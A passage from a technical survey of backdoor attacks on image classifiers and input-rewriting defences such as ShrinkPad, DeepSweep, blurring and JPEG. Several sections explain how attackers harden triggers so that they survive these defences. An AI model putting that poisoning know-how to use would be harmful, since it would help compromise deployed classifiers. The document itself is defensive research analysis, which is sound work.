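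The same training detail probably explains why ShrinkPad reduced clean accuracy so little, although Li and colleagues did not test the link. If the border was black, the usual default, their networks had trained on many shifted pictures with black margins up to four pixels wide. A ShrinkPad-4 image looks much like these, except that its content is an eighth smaller. A network trained without such shifts might classify ShrinkPad's output less accurately, and in their 2026 re-test Yu and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall from 88.41% to 57.99% on a BadNets model.

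The attacker can instead stamp the patch before the same augmentation. Of the 81 positions the random window can take, 25 keep the whole patch in the picture, 24 cut off part of it, and 32 remove it. The 25 that keep it whole put it in exactly the 25 places to which ShrinkPad-4 can later move it. A backdoor that survived this training should be much harder to stop with ShrinkPad, and the same paper describes an enhanced attack that deliberately uses this idea and defeats both Flip and ShrinkPad.

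The backdoor may not survive, however. When Turner and colleagues applied random flips and 2-pixel crops after stamping the trigger onto training images, a trigger in one corner became essentially ineffective. A trigger stamped in all four corners worked better with augmentation than without it. The researchers suspect that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, so the network relies more on the trigger. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) similarly reports that random rotations, crops and flips weakened triggers fixed in one place but did less harm to image-wide triggers and sometimes helped them. Both studies concern attacks that leave the training labels correct, which makes the network less likely to learn the trigger. Augmentation would presumably be less effective against a BadNets attacker who mislabels a quarter of the training set.

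Whether the trigger is realistically stamped before or after augmentation depends on the attacker. An insider who slips images into a data collection has to stamp them first, because the victim's own software does the augmenting. A company that trains the network for a customer can stamp them last. Li, Ya and colleagues (2023) note in *BackdoorBox*, a software toolbox for attacks and defences, that most existing implementations add the trigger only at the end of the image transformations, as such a company could. Their toolbox lets the user add it at any point. Good results for ShrinkPad against networks trained with the trigger stamped last are therefore little evidence of how well it works against an insider.

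Differences in training may also explain conflicting results with cameras. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary BadNets backdoor failed on every picture they show, whereas Gu and colleagues' Post-it note worked on a real stop sign. Gu and colleagues' network learned from road photographs, in which signs, and presumably the stickers on them, appeared at many positions and sizes, so its backdoor would have had to tolerate more of this variation.

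### Requirements and assumptions

ShrinkPad needs only the incoming image and permission to alter it, not clean images, model parameters or confidence scores. The defender chooses only the shrinking size. In Li and colleagues' tests, setup took essentially no time, compared with about 2,000 seconds to train the autoencoder and 30,000 to 80,000 seconds for Neural Cleanse. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) measured ShrinkPad at roughly 3 to 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics card.

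Larger images presumably need a larger shrinking size, but the 2020 experiments didn't test this because they used only 32×32 images. Shrinking by four pixels reduces a CIFAR-10 image's width by an eighth but a 256-pixel-wide photograph's by only 1.6%, so the same setting would barely change the size of a trigger in the photograph.

A more basic assumption is that the backdoor depends on the trigger's location and appearance, which can be true of large triggers as well as small ones. Li and colleagues also tested a trigger made from a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern computed to mislead a classifier on many different images. Flip cut ASR from 100% to 3.6% on VGG-19 and 0.7% on ResNet-34, while ShrinkPad-4 cut it to 12.4% and 6.2%. Neural Cleanse left ASR at 100% on both networks.

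Disrupting an image-wide pattern does not remove it from the object, though, and the 2020 results do not report PA. Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the true label returns. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the classifier's output. In their examples for the standard attacks, these pixels lay mainly on the patch before ShrinkPad and on the object afterwards. For BadNets, they also compared which internal channels contributed most to the output over 100 test images. These channels were much the same for triggered images rewritten by ShrinkPad as for clean ones.

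Ahlers and colleagues did measure PA, and it varied widely. On one network design trained on CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad recovered the true label for 67.43% of images with a BadNets patch and 33.82% of those with a blended trigger. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, the figures were 27.06% and 4.14%. But ShrinkPad reached 91.73% on GTSRB against FTrojan, an attack that hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that some triggers are very sensitive to resizing.

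They report no ASR for ShrinkPad, so the 4.14% could mean either that the blended backdoor still worked or that the classifier could no longer recognize a shrunken sign with a pattern over it. Yu and colleagues' results for a blended trigger on GTSRB, an ASR of 3.58% and a PA of only 31.13%, make the second explanation more likely, though they come from a different network.

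## Noise, blurring, compression and searched combinations of transformations

ShrinkPad and Flip move a trigger but keep most of its pattern. Noise, blurring, reduced colour depth and compression instead change pixel values without moving anything. When Li and colleagues added noise to whole images, clean accuracy collapsed and the patch still triggered the backdoor. Blurring, reduced colour depth and compression affect triggers differently, and each can erase some triggers but hardly changes others.

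### Four operations on one small patch

A 3×3 checkerboard trigger might have light pixels of brightness 228 and dark pixels of 28 on a uniform grey background of 128. If an attacker blends the same patch into the background at a strength of 0.2, the trigger is fainter, with values of 148 and 108.

Noise adds a random number to every pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 is as large as the faint patch's contrast with the background. The strong patch differs from the background by 100, so it stays plainly visible.

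Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. With a 3×3 window, the strong checkerboard's centre pixel falls from 228 to 139, because the window's five light and four dark pixels nearly cancel out. But a solid white 5×5 square would keep a pure white core of 3×3 pixels. Blurring therefore works against fine patterns, even strong ones, but poorly against plain shapes.

A median filter takes the middle value of the window instead of the average. In a 5×5 window, a 3×3 patch fills at most 9 of the 25 places, so on an even background it vanishes completely. (In the very corner of an image, this depends on how the filter fills the part of the window that lies outside.)

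Reducing the colour depth rounds brightness to a few levels, which can erase a trigger or strengthen it. With eight evenly spaced levels, the strong patch barely changes. In the faint patch, the light pixels round to 146, the same as the background, but the dark pixels round to 109, which increases their difference from the background from 20 to 37.

### The same patch inside a JPEG block

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels. It subtracts 128 from each brightness value and then describes the block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, which range from even brightness to the finest checks. This step is the discrete cosine transform (DCT):

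F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here f(x,y) is the brightness of a pixel after the subtraction, and u and v run from 0 to 7 and set how fine the pattern is in each direction. C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. JPEG divides each of the 64 numbers by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. This rounding loses information. The steps are larger for fine patterns, and range from 10 to 121 in the standard's example table for brightness, which common software uses at quality 50.

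On a 32×32 image, a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner lies inside a single block. For the strong checkerboard, the nine patterns that are finest in both directions carry 76% of the energy (the sum of the squared numbers). The largest number is 124 and its rounding step is 120, so it rounds to one step and is decoded as 120. The other eight also round to one step rather than zero. In the decoded image, the patch's light pixels lie between 214 and 255 and its dark ones between 0 and 43, so compression has preserved the checkerboard and, if anything, raised its contrast.

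For the faint version, all 64 numbers are a fifth as large, so they all round to zero and the block becomes plain grey. Erasing the strong patch as well would take rounding steps about three times as large, which would also remove much of the object's detail in every other block. A solid white patch of the same size is harder to erase, because the four coarsest patterns carry 71% of its energy and JPEG rounds those in smaller steps.

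### High-frequency traces

High frequencies in an image are rapid changes of brightness from one pixel to the next. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, applied the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to whole images with and without triggers. In clean photographs, colours mostly change gradually, so low frequencies dominate and higher ones weaken roughly with the square of the frequency. The images with triggers all contained strong high-frequency components. The triggers included a white square, watermarks, a blended Hello Kitty image, nearly invisible perturbations and facial features made by a generative network.

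A small patch has sharp edges, and because the DCT is linear, stamping the patch onto an image adds its spectrum to the image's. Invisible perturbations are rapid fluctuations, and generative networks leave traces when they enlarge their internal images. In blended triggers, the high frequencies more likely come from the cartoon's hard outlines than from the mixing of two unrelated pictures, which is Zeng and colleagues' explanation. By the same linearity, a weighted mix of two pictures can't be stronger at any frequency than the stronger of the two.

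A detector trained on the spectra of clean images and of images with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends used the traces to catch 98.5% of triggered images on average, although its training data did not include the real triggers. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used pixels instead of spectra caught 1.38% of the images with a white square. The spectral detector's figures for traffic signs imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the clean images.

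The finding suggests but doesn't establish that blurring and compression will disable most triggers with little loss of clean accuracy, since both mainly remove fine detail, which clean images have little of. Zeng and colleagues did not test this. A detector needs only some trace of the trigger, whereas a defender has to remove the part that the backdoor responds to. A white square leaves high-frequency traces at its edges, but the network may have learned to respond to a bright corner, which survives blurring. Networks can learn coarse triggers. When Zeng and colleagues smoothed random patches and photographs before training on them, the attacks still succeeded 75.54% of the time on average, and attackers can do better by computing smooth triggers. Blurring and compression may also reduce clean accuracy, because classifiers use the little fine detail that photographs have. Some later defences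 blur the image anyway, then use a diffusion model to restore the detail.

The limited direct evidence does not favour the prediction. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used objects worn on the face, such as sunglasses, a bandana or white tape, as triggers for face recognition, and applied increasingly strong blur, JPEG compression and noise to the test photographs. With sunglasses and the bandana, the attacks kept succeeding even after the model's accuracy on faces had visibly dropped. For some smaller triggers, accuracy and attack success fell together, which doesn't help a defender either. These are all coarse, high-contrast objects, which the block example suggests would survive. However, *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) reports that a trigger made of scattered pixel changes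 also resisted smoothing, so fineness alone doesn't make a trigger easy to blur away.

A defender can also alter the image's frequency spectrum directly. *Check Your Other Door!* (2021) proposes two defences that do this, but they target the paper's own attack, which hides its trigger in frequencies to which the model is especially sensitive.

### Adding noise many times and taking a vote

A single noisy copy of an image is hard to classify. Sarkar, Alkindi and Maniatakos (2020), in *Backdoor Suppression in Neural Networks using Input Fuzzing and Majority Voting*, therefore make many copies, add different random noise to each, and output the label the suspect classifier gives most often. They argue that an image contains many features of the object and few of the trigger, so the right amount of noise obscures the trigger before it obscures the object.

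The defender has to find the right amount of noise without knowing the trigger. Sarkar and colleagues used dummy triggers, such as a dot and a small pattern, and plotted accuracy on noisy copies of the triggered images against the noise level. They tested uniform noise, Gaussian noise and noise on a random subset of the pixels, and kept the settings that suppressed most of the dummies. The method therefore depends on the real trigger resembling the dummies.

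According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the experiments used 22 noisy copies of each image, which made classification more than 23 times slower. Sarkar and colleagues report a maximum of 97.3 milliseconds per image when the copies are processed one at a time, or 4.2 milliseconds when they are processed in parallel.

For triggers not used in the tuning, accuracy on triggered images rose by 91.8% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. These are probably percentage points, in which case a large share of the CIFAR-10 images still received a wrong label. The overview gives the remaining ASR as 10% for MNIST and 50% for CIFAR-10, but *FaceHack* (2020), which Sarkar and Maniatakos wrote with another colleague, gives about 10% at most for both.

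Voting reduces the random errors that noise causes, but it also amplifies whichever label is more likely in each copy. Suppose each of 22 copies independently has a 70% chance of receiving the true label and otherwise receives the target label. The true label then wins a majority about 96% of the time. If the two chances are swapped, the target label wins just as often. Voting can therefore help only if the noise disables the trigger in most copies.

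*FaceHack* tested noise against filters from a social-media app, which alter more than three quarters of a face photograph, and against natural expressions such as a smile. The researchers found the noise level that best suppressed each trigger and measured clean accuracy at that level, without going on to the vote. With the filters, clean accuracy fell from above 90% to between 41% and 71%. With the expressions, it fell close to chance, and at most a fifth of the triggered images regained their true label. The filter that makes people look younger was an exception. All of its triggered images regained their true label, because the filter smooths the skin and noise makes it rough again, but clean accuracy at that setting was only 54%.

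### DeepSweep's search

How well noise, blur and the other transformations work depends on the trigger, so a defender might combine several. *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searched for a good combination among 71 image transformations. These were 22 geometric changes, 16 kinds of compression or quantisation, 27 kinds of noise or colour distortion, and 6 more elaborate methods that researchers had designed to counter adversarial perturbations. Members of the DeepSweep team had designed two of those six. Unlike pure input purification, DeepSweep also retrains the suspect classifier.

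The search used three backdoored models. Two were CIFAR-10 classifiers with computed perturbations as triggers, one nearly invisible and one limited to a few pixels in the bottom right corner, where it is visible. The third recognised celebrities from the PubFig collection and had a watermark across the whole photograph as its trigger. The search had four steps:

1. Apply each function alone to 200 clean and 200 triggered images per model, and keep it only if CA stays above 70% on all three models.
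2. Rank the remaining functions by average ASR and take the best six.
3. Transform 10,000 clean images with all six functions in sequence and fine-tune each backdoored model on them for five epochs, that is, five passes through the images.
4. Try every combination of the six on incoming triggered images and pick the one with the lowest average ASR on the fine-tuned models.

Three of the six were median filters, each combined with a change of brightness or size. The others were a lens-like distortion, a transformation similar to ShrinkPad, and a random transformation that shifts the image by up to 16% of its width, rotates it by up to 4 degrees and rescales it slightly. For incoming images, the search chose two of the median filters followed by the random transformation.

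Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and reduced colour depth were all in the library, but none made the shortlist. A transformation could make the shortlist while barely reducing attack success, since the lens distortion in sixth place left the attack success rate between 89% and 99%. At the settings tested, each of the four must therefore have either reduced clean accuracy to 70% or less on at least one model or barely weakened the attacks. Median filters and geometric changes did better, which agrees with Li and colleagues' advice to prefer spatial transformations.

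Qiu and colleagues then tested the result on five more attacks and compared it with Flip and ShrinkPad-4. The table gives CA / ASR in percent, and its first three rows are the attacks used in the search. In the "all-to-all" attack, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one instead of to a single target class.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-4 | DeepSweep |
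|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 98.5 | 90.0 / 96.5 | 85.5 / 73.5 | 81.0 / 18.0 |
| Corner perturbation, CIFAR-10 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 89.0 / 97.5 | 85.0 / 98.5 | 82.5 / 8.0 |
| Watermark, PubFig | 96.0 / 100 | 93.0 / 38.5 | 96.0 / 99.5 | 91.0 / 1.0 |
| Watermark, CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 100 | 83.0 / 88.0 | 72.0 / 100 | 78.5 / 4.5 |
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 100 | 77.5 / 9.0 | 80.0 / 7.5 | 78.0 / 4.0 |
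| Coloured square, PubFig | 95.5 / 100 | 91.5 / 1.5 | 94.0 / 1.5 | 87.0 / 1.5 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 96.0 / 98.5 | 53.5 / 0.5 | 94.5 / 8.0 | 90.5 / 3.5 |
| BadNets all-to-all, CIFAR-10 | 87.5 / 67.0 | 85.5 / 2.0 | 62.5 / 13.0 | 76.5 / 2.0 |

DeepSweep's average ASR was 5.3%, against 50.2% for ShrinkPad-4 and 41.7% for Flip, and average CA was about 83% for all three. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the watermarks and perturbations. Against the squares, at least one of the two simple methods did about as well without any clean data, usually with higher CA. Flip's CA of 53.5% on GTSRB is what one would expect from mirroring traffic signs. Surprisingly, the corner perturbation survived both simple methods, even though it sits where a patch would. Qiu and colleagues chose its target label based on how a clean network classified the trigger, so the trigger may already have looked like the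 target class regardless of its position.

They report no PA, so some of the failed attacks may still have produced a wrong label other than the attacker's target. For two of the attacks on faces, they mapped which regions drove the classifier's decision. These regions were on the trigger before the defence and on the face afterwards.

### Rewriting the input or changing the model

On the three search attacks, changing the model does most of the work. Qiu and colleagues also tested the two halves of the defence separately, again with CA / ASR in percent:

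| Treatment | Invisible perturbation | Corner perturbation | Watermark on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 / 98.5 | 89.5 / 99.0 | 96.0 / 100 |
| Six functions on the input, original model | 61.0 / 42.0 | 64.5 / 13.5 | 40.0 / 36.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, original input | 78.5 / 39.0 | 80.0 / 11.0 | 90.0 / 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, six functions on the input | 79.0 / 20.5 | 80.5 / 8.0 | 84.0 / 1.0 |
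| Fine-tuned model, three functions on the input | 81.0 / 18.0 | 82.5 / 8.0 | 91.0 / 1.0 |

Fine-tuning alone removed the watermark backdoor and nearly removed the corner-perturbation backdoor. Also rewriting the input clearly helped only against the invisible perturbation, where it roughly halved the remaining ASR. The other differences between the last three rows are mostly too small to interpret, because each figure is based on 200 images, so one percentage point is two images.

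By contrast, rewriting the images was decisive against the coloured square on faces. Fine-tuning alone could leave ASR at 100%, while the full defence cut it to 1.5%. But ShrinkPad-4 reached the same 1.5% on the original model and kept CA seven points higher.

Fine-tuning also protects clean accuracy. The six functions lowered CA on faces to 40% with the original model and to 84% with the fine-tuned one, which had learned to recognise distorted images. A defender who has only black-box access or little labelled data gets neither benefit. Fine-tuning used 10,000 images, about nine tenths of PubFig's original training set of 11,070.

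### Breadth against accumulated damage

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has reason to combine operations, because an operation that fails against one trigger may work against another. In DeepSweep's single-function tests, for example, the random shift and rotation cut ASR to 25% for the corner perturbation but left it at 87% for the watermark. Stacking all six functions on the original models gave a lower ASR than the best single function for each trigger: 42% versus 64.5% for the invisible perturbation, 13.5% versus 25% for the corner perturbation, and 36% versus 82% for the watermark.

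The damage to CA also accumulated across the six functions. On faces, no single function took CA below 74%, and the median filter that did best against the watermark kept it at 94%, but all six together reduced it to 40%. Compared with that filter, the stack lowered ASR by a further 46 points but also lowered CA by a further 54, even though most incoming images are presumably clean.

A combination of fewer functions might do better. Three functions worked at least as well as six on the fine-tuned models, and Qiu and colleagues note that several of the six resize the image, so stacking them needlessly repeats some of the damage. They don't report how the three functions perform on the original models, which a black-box defender would need to know.

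Testing on eight attacks also gives only limited evidence that the defence works broadly. The five attacks held back for validation used squares and a watermark, and Qiu and colleagues claim only that the defence extends to new attacks within the categories searched. They exclude accessories such as glasses, and they did not test warping or sample-specific triggers. They argue that the random shifts would make it hard for an attacker to adapt, but they did not test this. Attackers can train triggers to survive compression and other known transformations.

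Voting over separately transformed copies would avoid the accumulated damage, since each copy would undergo only one operation. But it would not have stopped the watermark. Each of the six functions alone left the watermark's attack success rate at 82% or more, so the classifier would have given most copies the attacker's label.

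## Triggers trained to survive transformations

ShrinkPad stops a corner patch because the network learned to respond to it in one place and at one size. An attacker can avoid this weakness by training the network on the trigger in many places and sizes. Li and colleagues did so in the paper that introduced ShrinkPad. They stamped the trigger onto an image, then randomly mirrored, shrank and padded the result before training the network on it.

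### Averaging over transformations

Their enhanced attack trains the network to solve

min_w E_θ [ E_(x,y) L(C(x; w), y) ]

Here w denotes the network's parameters, C(x; w) its output on image x, and L the loss given the label y. The inner average is over clean images with their true labels and triggered images with the target label. θ is one setting of the transformation applied to the triggered images, such as "mirrored, shrunk by three pixels, placed at the top left". The outer average, E_θ, is over every setting the attacker wants the trigger to survive. Ordinary backdoor training has only one setting, which leaves the triggered images unchanged. A network that responds to the patch only in its original corner would have a high loss at most of the other settings, so training pushes it towards responding to the patch across all of them.

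Li and colleagues allowed shrinking by up to 4 pixels. If every whole number from 0 to 4 is possible, there are 55 combinations of size and position, or 110 with mirroring. Training on every combination for each image would be slow, so the attack draws one at random for each image. In the BadNets attack, about 12,500 training images carried the trigger, so each combination came up more than 100 times per pass on average.

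The table gives the ASR of the enhanced attacks in percent, with a plus sign marking the enhanced version.

| Network and attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, BadNets+ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19, blended+ | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 98.7 |
| VGG-19, label-consistent+ | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-34, BadNets+ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
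| ResNet-34, blended+ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-34, label-consistent+ | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

ShrinkPad-4 had kept the success rate of the ordinary versions of these attacks below 5%. Saliency maps are consistent with the change. With the backdoors trained to survive transformations, the pixels that most affected the output were still on the trigger after ShrinkPad, whereas with the ordinary backdoors they had moved to the object.

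Making the label-consistent attack robust lowered its ASR without a defence from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned images, a quarter of one class or about 1,250, which leaves only about 11 for each setting. Surprisingly, ShrinkPad made this version of the attack more successful. Most triggered training images had been shrunken pictures with black margins, so ShrinkPad's output probably resembled them more closely than an untouched image did.

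If only triggered images had those black margins in training, the network might have learned the margins as a second trigger. ShrinkPad would then have added that trigger itself, spoiling the experiment. Li and colleagues therefore also transformed the clean training images when they tested the attacks against defences. This makes the results more convincing, but it assumes an attacker who controls all of training. An insider who can only add images to a dataset can't transform the images already there or those added by others. If the margins did become a trigger, clean images would also receive the target label after ShrinkPad, and the defender would soon notice the loss of accuracy.

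### Triggers that have to work through a camera

Moving a camera also transforms the image. In a photograph, a road sign and any sticker on it get smaller when the camera moves back, shift right when it points slightly left, and look distorted from an oblique angle. Li and colleagues argue that common spatial transformations approximate these changes, so the enhanced attack should also work on photographed objects. ShrinkPad resembles stepping back slightly and changing the camera's aim at random, so an attacker who prepares a trigger for cameras may also defeat ShrinkPad without knowing about it.

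Li and colleagues tested this with the photographs of printed CIFAR-10 images on which the ordinary BadNets backdoor had failed. The enhanced backdoor produced the target label, "deer", for every photograph they show, whether taken from near or far. It also worked on photographs of scenes very unlike the CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that the network had linked the trigger to the label so strongly that it partly ignored the rest of the picture. However, they show only a few examples, taken mainly at different distances, and report no success rate, so we can't tell from this test how often the attack would fail in ordinary use.

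*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* used real objects instead of simulated changes. The researchers chose seven off-the-shelf objects of different sizes and colours as triggers for face recognition. They photographed people wearing them indoors and outdoors against various backgrounds, because they knew of no public dataset in which the same object appeared on many people. The trigger's position, size, angle and lighting vary naturally in such photographs, which serves the same purpose as random transformations. However, the attacker needs photographs of people from the training set wearing the object, and the study assumes that the attacker can poison the images of every person.

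Spatial rewriting seems poorly suited to triggers that people wear. Shifting a photograph moves the face and the sunglasses together, and a useful face recogniser has to tolerate such shifts anyway. In the same study, blur and compression also did little against sunglasses or a bandana.

It may be easier to find out which object is the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) proposes a method that examines a compromised network and tries to identify its trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The right object was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, against 56% for a simple brute-force search. An operator who knew the trigger could ask visitors to take it off instead of altering photographs.

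### Surviving compression and blurring

Websites compress uploaded images to save storage and bandwidth, so an attacker who wants to send triggered images through one has a reason to make the triggers survive compression, even if no defender is involved. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on triggered images and compressed copies of them. They also added a term to the loss that penalises differences between the network's internal features for an image and for its compressed copy, so that the network learns to treat the two alike.

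They tested three triggers: a pattern of Gaussian noise, the word "TEST" as a logo, and a TrojanNN pattern, which an attacker computes from a network to activate chosen neurons. The table gives ASR in percent after JPEG compression at quality 50. VGGFace is a collection of face photographs, and they used the photographs of 100 people.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, resistant | VGGFace, ordinary | VGGFace, resistant |
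|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6.63 | 98.77 | 11.45 | 81.75 |
| Logo | 85.58 | 99.39 | 96.05 | 99.45 |
| TrojanNN | 54.73 | 99.68 | 96.55 | 99.70 |

The special training lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It made a large difference to the noise trigger and a smaller one to triggers that already survived compression fairly well. According to the paper's abstract, compression reduces the ASR of common attacks to below 10%, but among these results only noise on CIFAR-10 fell that far. The logo kept an ASR of 85.58% on the same dataset without special training. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a single JPEG block, where bold patterns survived. JPEG is therefore an unreliable defence even against attackers who haven't planned for it.

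Heavier compression helps the defender only in some cases. On CIFAR-10, compression at any quality setting above 30 barely reduced the success of the resistant attacks. On VGGFace, the noise trigger weakened noticeably below quality 50, but the other two triggers did not.

A trigger without fine detail should survive both JPEG compression and blurring. If a pattern consists of alternating light and dark columns, each one pixel wide, averaging over a 3×3 window cuts its contrast to a third and swaps light with dark. The same blur leaves 95% of the contrast if the brightness instead varies as a smooth wave that repeats every 16 pixels. A blur wide enough to remove that wave would also remove most of the detail in a 32-pixel-wide image.

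Zeng and colleagues designed such smooth triggers. Filtering existing triggers worked less well, so they treated the design as two nested problems, adjusting the pattern and training a network on it, and solved them approximately. They aimed to avoid detection rather than to survive rewriting, so the triggers' resistance to blur and JPEG is an expectation based on how these operations work. The closest measured evidence is that the logo survived in Xue and colleagues' tests, but a logo has sharp edges that smooth triggers lack.

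### ShrinkPad against hardened patches in 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 tested ShrinkPad against patches that the attacker had hardened with simulated physical changes. Yu and colleagues used PhysicalBA, from Li and colleagues' 2021 paper on physical attacks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, used an attack they call Physical. The table gives ASR before and after ShrinkPad, and how many points ShrinkPad lowered CA on the hardened model and on an ordinary BadNets model from the same paper.

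| Test | ASR before | ASR after | CA lost, hardened | CA lost, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 91.14 | 3.1 | 30.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, Imagenette | 69.09 | 85.26 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| Yu and colleagues, GTSRB | 100 | 3.04 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, CIFAR-10 | 99.99 | 10.13 | 7.6 | 20.9 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, ImageNet-10 | 88.64 | 76.15 | 2.7 | 13.0 |

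On Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, the defence raised ASR by 16 points and cut the share of triggered images classified correctly from 37.60% to 23.13%. The most likely reason, as with the label-consistent attack on VGG-19, is that shrunken images looked more like the training images than untouched ones did.

Judging by its classes, ImageNet-10 appears to be Imagenette, so the two results on large photographs agree fairly well. These results are hard to explain by shrinking too slight to affect large photographs, since ShrinkPad cut the ASR of ordinary BadNets patches to 1.07% in one paper and 8.43% in the other. The results on small images disagree, with final ASR ranging from 3% to 91%.

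In the three tests where the trigger survived, ShrinkPad lowered the hardened model's CA by only 0.5 to 3.1 points, far less than it lowered the BadNets model's. The hardened networks had probably trained on shifted and resized pictures, which would explain why they recognised both the object and the trigger in ShrinkPad's output. On GTSRB, the PhysicalBA model's CA fell by 54 points, nearly as much as the BadNets model's. It behaves like a network that never trained on such pictures, in which case the attack was not actually hardened. Yu and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, and five models are too few to establish it.

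It explains Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's CIFAR-10 result less well. Their hardened model lost 7.6 points under ShrinkPad, but two of their other CIFAR-10 models, which had different kinds of trigger, lost about as much. Their set-up also differs from Yu and colleagues'. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 pixels, poisoned 10% of the training set rather than 5%, used a 3×3 patch rather than a 2×2 one, and attacked a ResNet-50 rather than a ResNet-34. Patch size probably isn't the reason, because a 7×7 patch gave almost the same ASR, 12.10%.

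The range of the transformations is a more likely explanation. If ShrinkPad moved or shrank the enlarged pictures further than the attacker had trained for, the backdoor should mostly fail, as it did in an experiment by Li and colleagues described below. The large loss of CA on the BadNets model also suggests larger transformations, since shrinking a 224-pixel picture by four pixels would hardly affect a classifier. But 10.13% is well above the roughly 1.5% that ordinary errors would produce if spread evenly across the nine wrong labels, so the backdoor seems to have kept working on some images.

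Readers can therefore infer little from an attack's name about how hard it is to stop. A test of ShrinkPad against a "physical" trigger is informative only if the attacker's training covered the shifts and sizes that the defender uses.

### Stronger, random and secret transformations

The defender chooses a transformation after the attacker has finished training, so they can use a stronger one than the attacker trained for. Li and colleagues tried this against their enhanced attacks, which were trained on images shrunk by up to 4 pixels. The attack success rate stayed very high when images were shrunk by up to 4 pixels and dropped sharply beyond that.

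But the attacker can predict how much the defender will shrink images, because the classifier still has to recognise the object. Shrinking a 32-pixel image to 20 pixels leaves 39% of its area, and few classifiers would cope well with that unless they had trained on such images. An attacker can train the trigger to survive shrinking up to the point where the defended classifier is no longer useful on clean images. When Li and colleagues widened the range of shrinking used to train the attacks beyond 4 pixels, BadNets+ and blended+ still succeeded about 100% of the time against ShrinkPad-4, so the wider range hardly weakened them. Each extra pixel of shrinking, however, is likely to reduce the defender's accuracy on clean images.

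Choosing the transformation at random has a real but limited use. If ShrinkPad always placed the picture at the top left, an attacker could work out where the patch would end up and stamp it somewhere else to compensate. A random position prevents this. It doesn't help against a backdoor that works at every position, as a short calculation shows. Let p(θ) be the chance that the defender draws setting θ, and ASR(θ) the attack's success rate at that setting. The overall rate is then

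ASR = Σ_θ p(θ) · ASR(θ) ≥ min_θ ASR(θ)

However the defender chooses the probabilities of the settings, the attack's overall success rate can't fall below its rate at the attacker's worst setting. Training minimises an average, so it doesn't guarantee a high success rate at that setting. For example, blended+ on VGG-19 succeeded 98.7% of the time under ShrinkPad-4. If the 25 positions were equally likely and every failure happened at just one of them, the attack would still succeed 67.5% of the time at that position. To exploit it, a defender would have to know which position it was, and finding out would require triggered images.

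Defenders benefit from keeping the kind of transformation secret, rather than the random draw. Li and colleagues concede that an adaptive attack is easy once the attacker knows which transformations the defender uses, but they expect attackers usually not to know and to train on a set of common ones instead. Xue and colleagues tested a wrong guess by training the noise trigger to resist only JPEG, then compressing the test images with JPEG2000 or WebP, which work differently. ASR was 67.9% and 72.4% respectively on CIFAR-10, and 66.3% and 68.8% on VGGFace. The attack therefore failed on roughly three images in ten, but all three formats are compression methods and remove similar detail. A different kind of transformation, such as generative rewriting, might do better, although attackers have developed triggers for that as well.

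The number of images the attacker can poison may be a more dependable limit. Covering more settings leaves fewer images for each, and the label-consistent attack weakened as its range grew. However, surviving a single kind of transformation takes only a modest number of poisoned images. With 1,000 triggered images and 300 compressed copies among the CIFAR-10 training images, Xue and colleagues' noise trigger survived JPEG compression 74.98% of the time, and with 600 copies it survived 95.02% of the time.

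## Finding the suspicious region and repainting it

A patch trigger on CIFAR-10 may cover less than 1% of the image, yet ShrinkPad, blurring and DeepSweep alter the whole picture, which lowers clean accuracy. A defender who knew where the trigger was could repaint that spot and leave the rest unchanged. Februus (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2020) finds the spot by mapping which regions contributed most to the classifier's label, which requires access to the classifier's parameters. It then cuts those regions out and fills the holes with a generative network.

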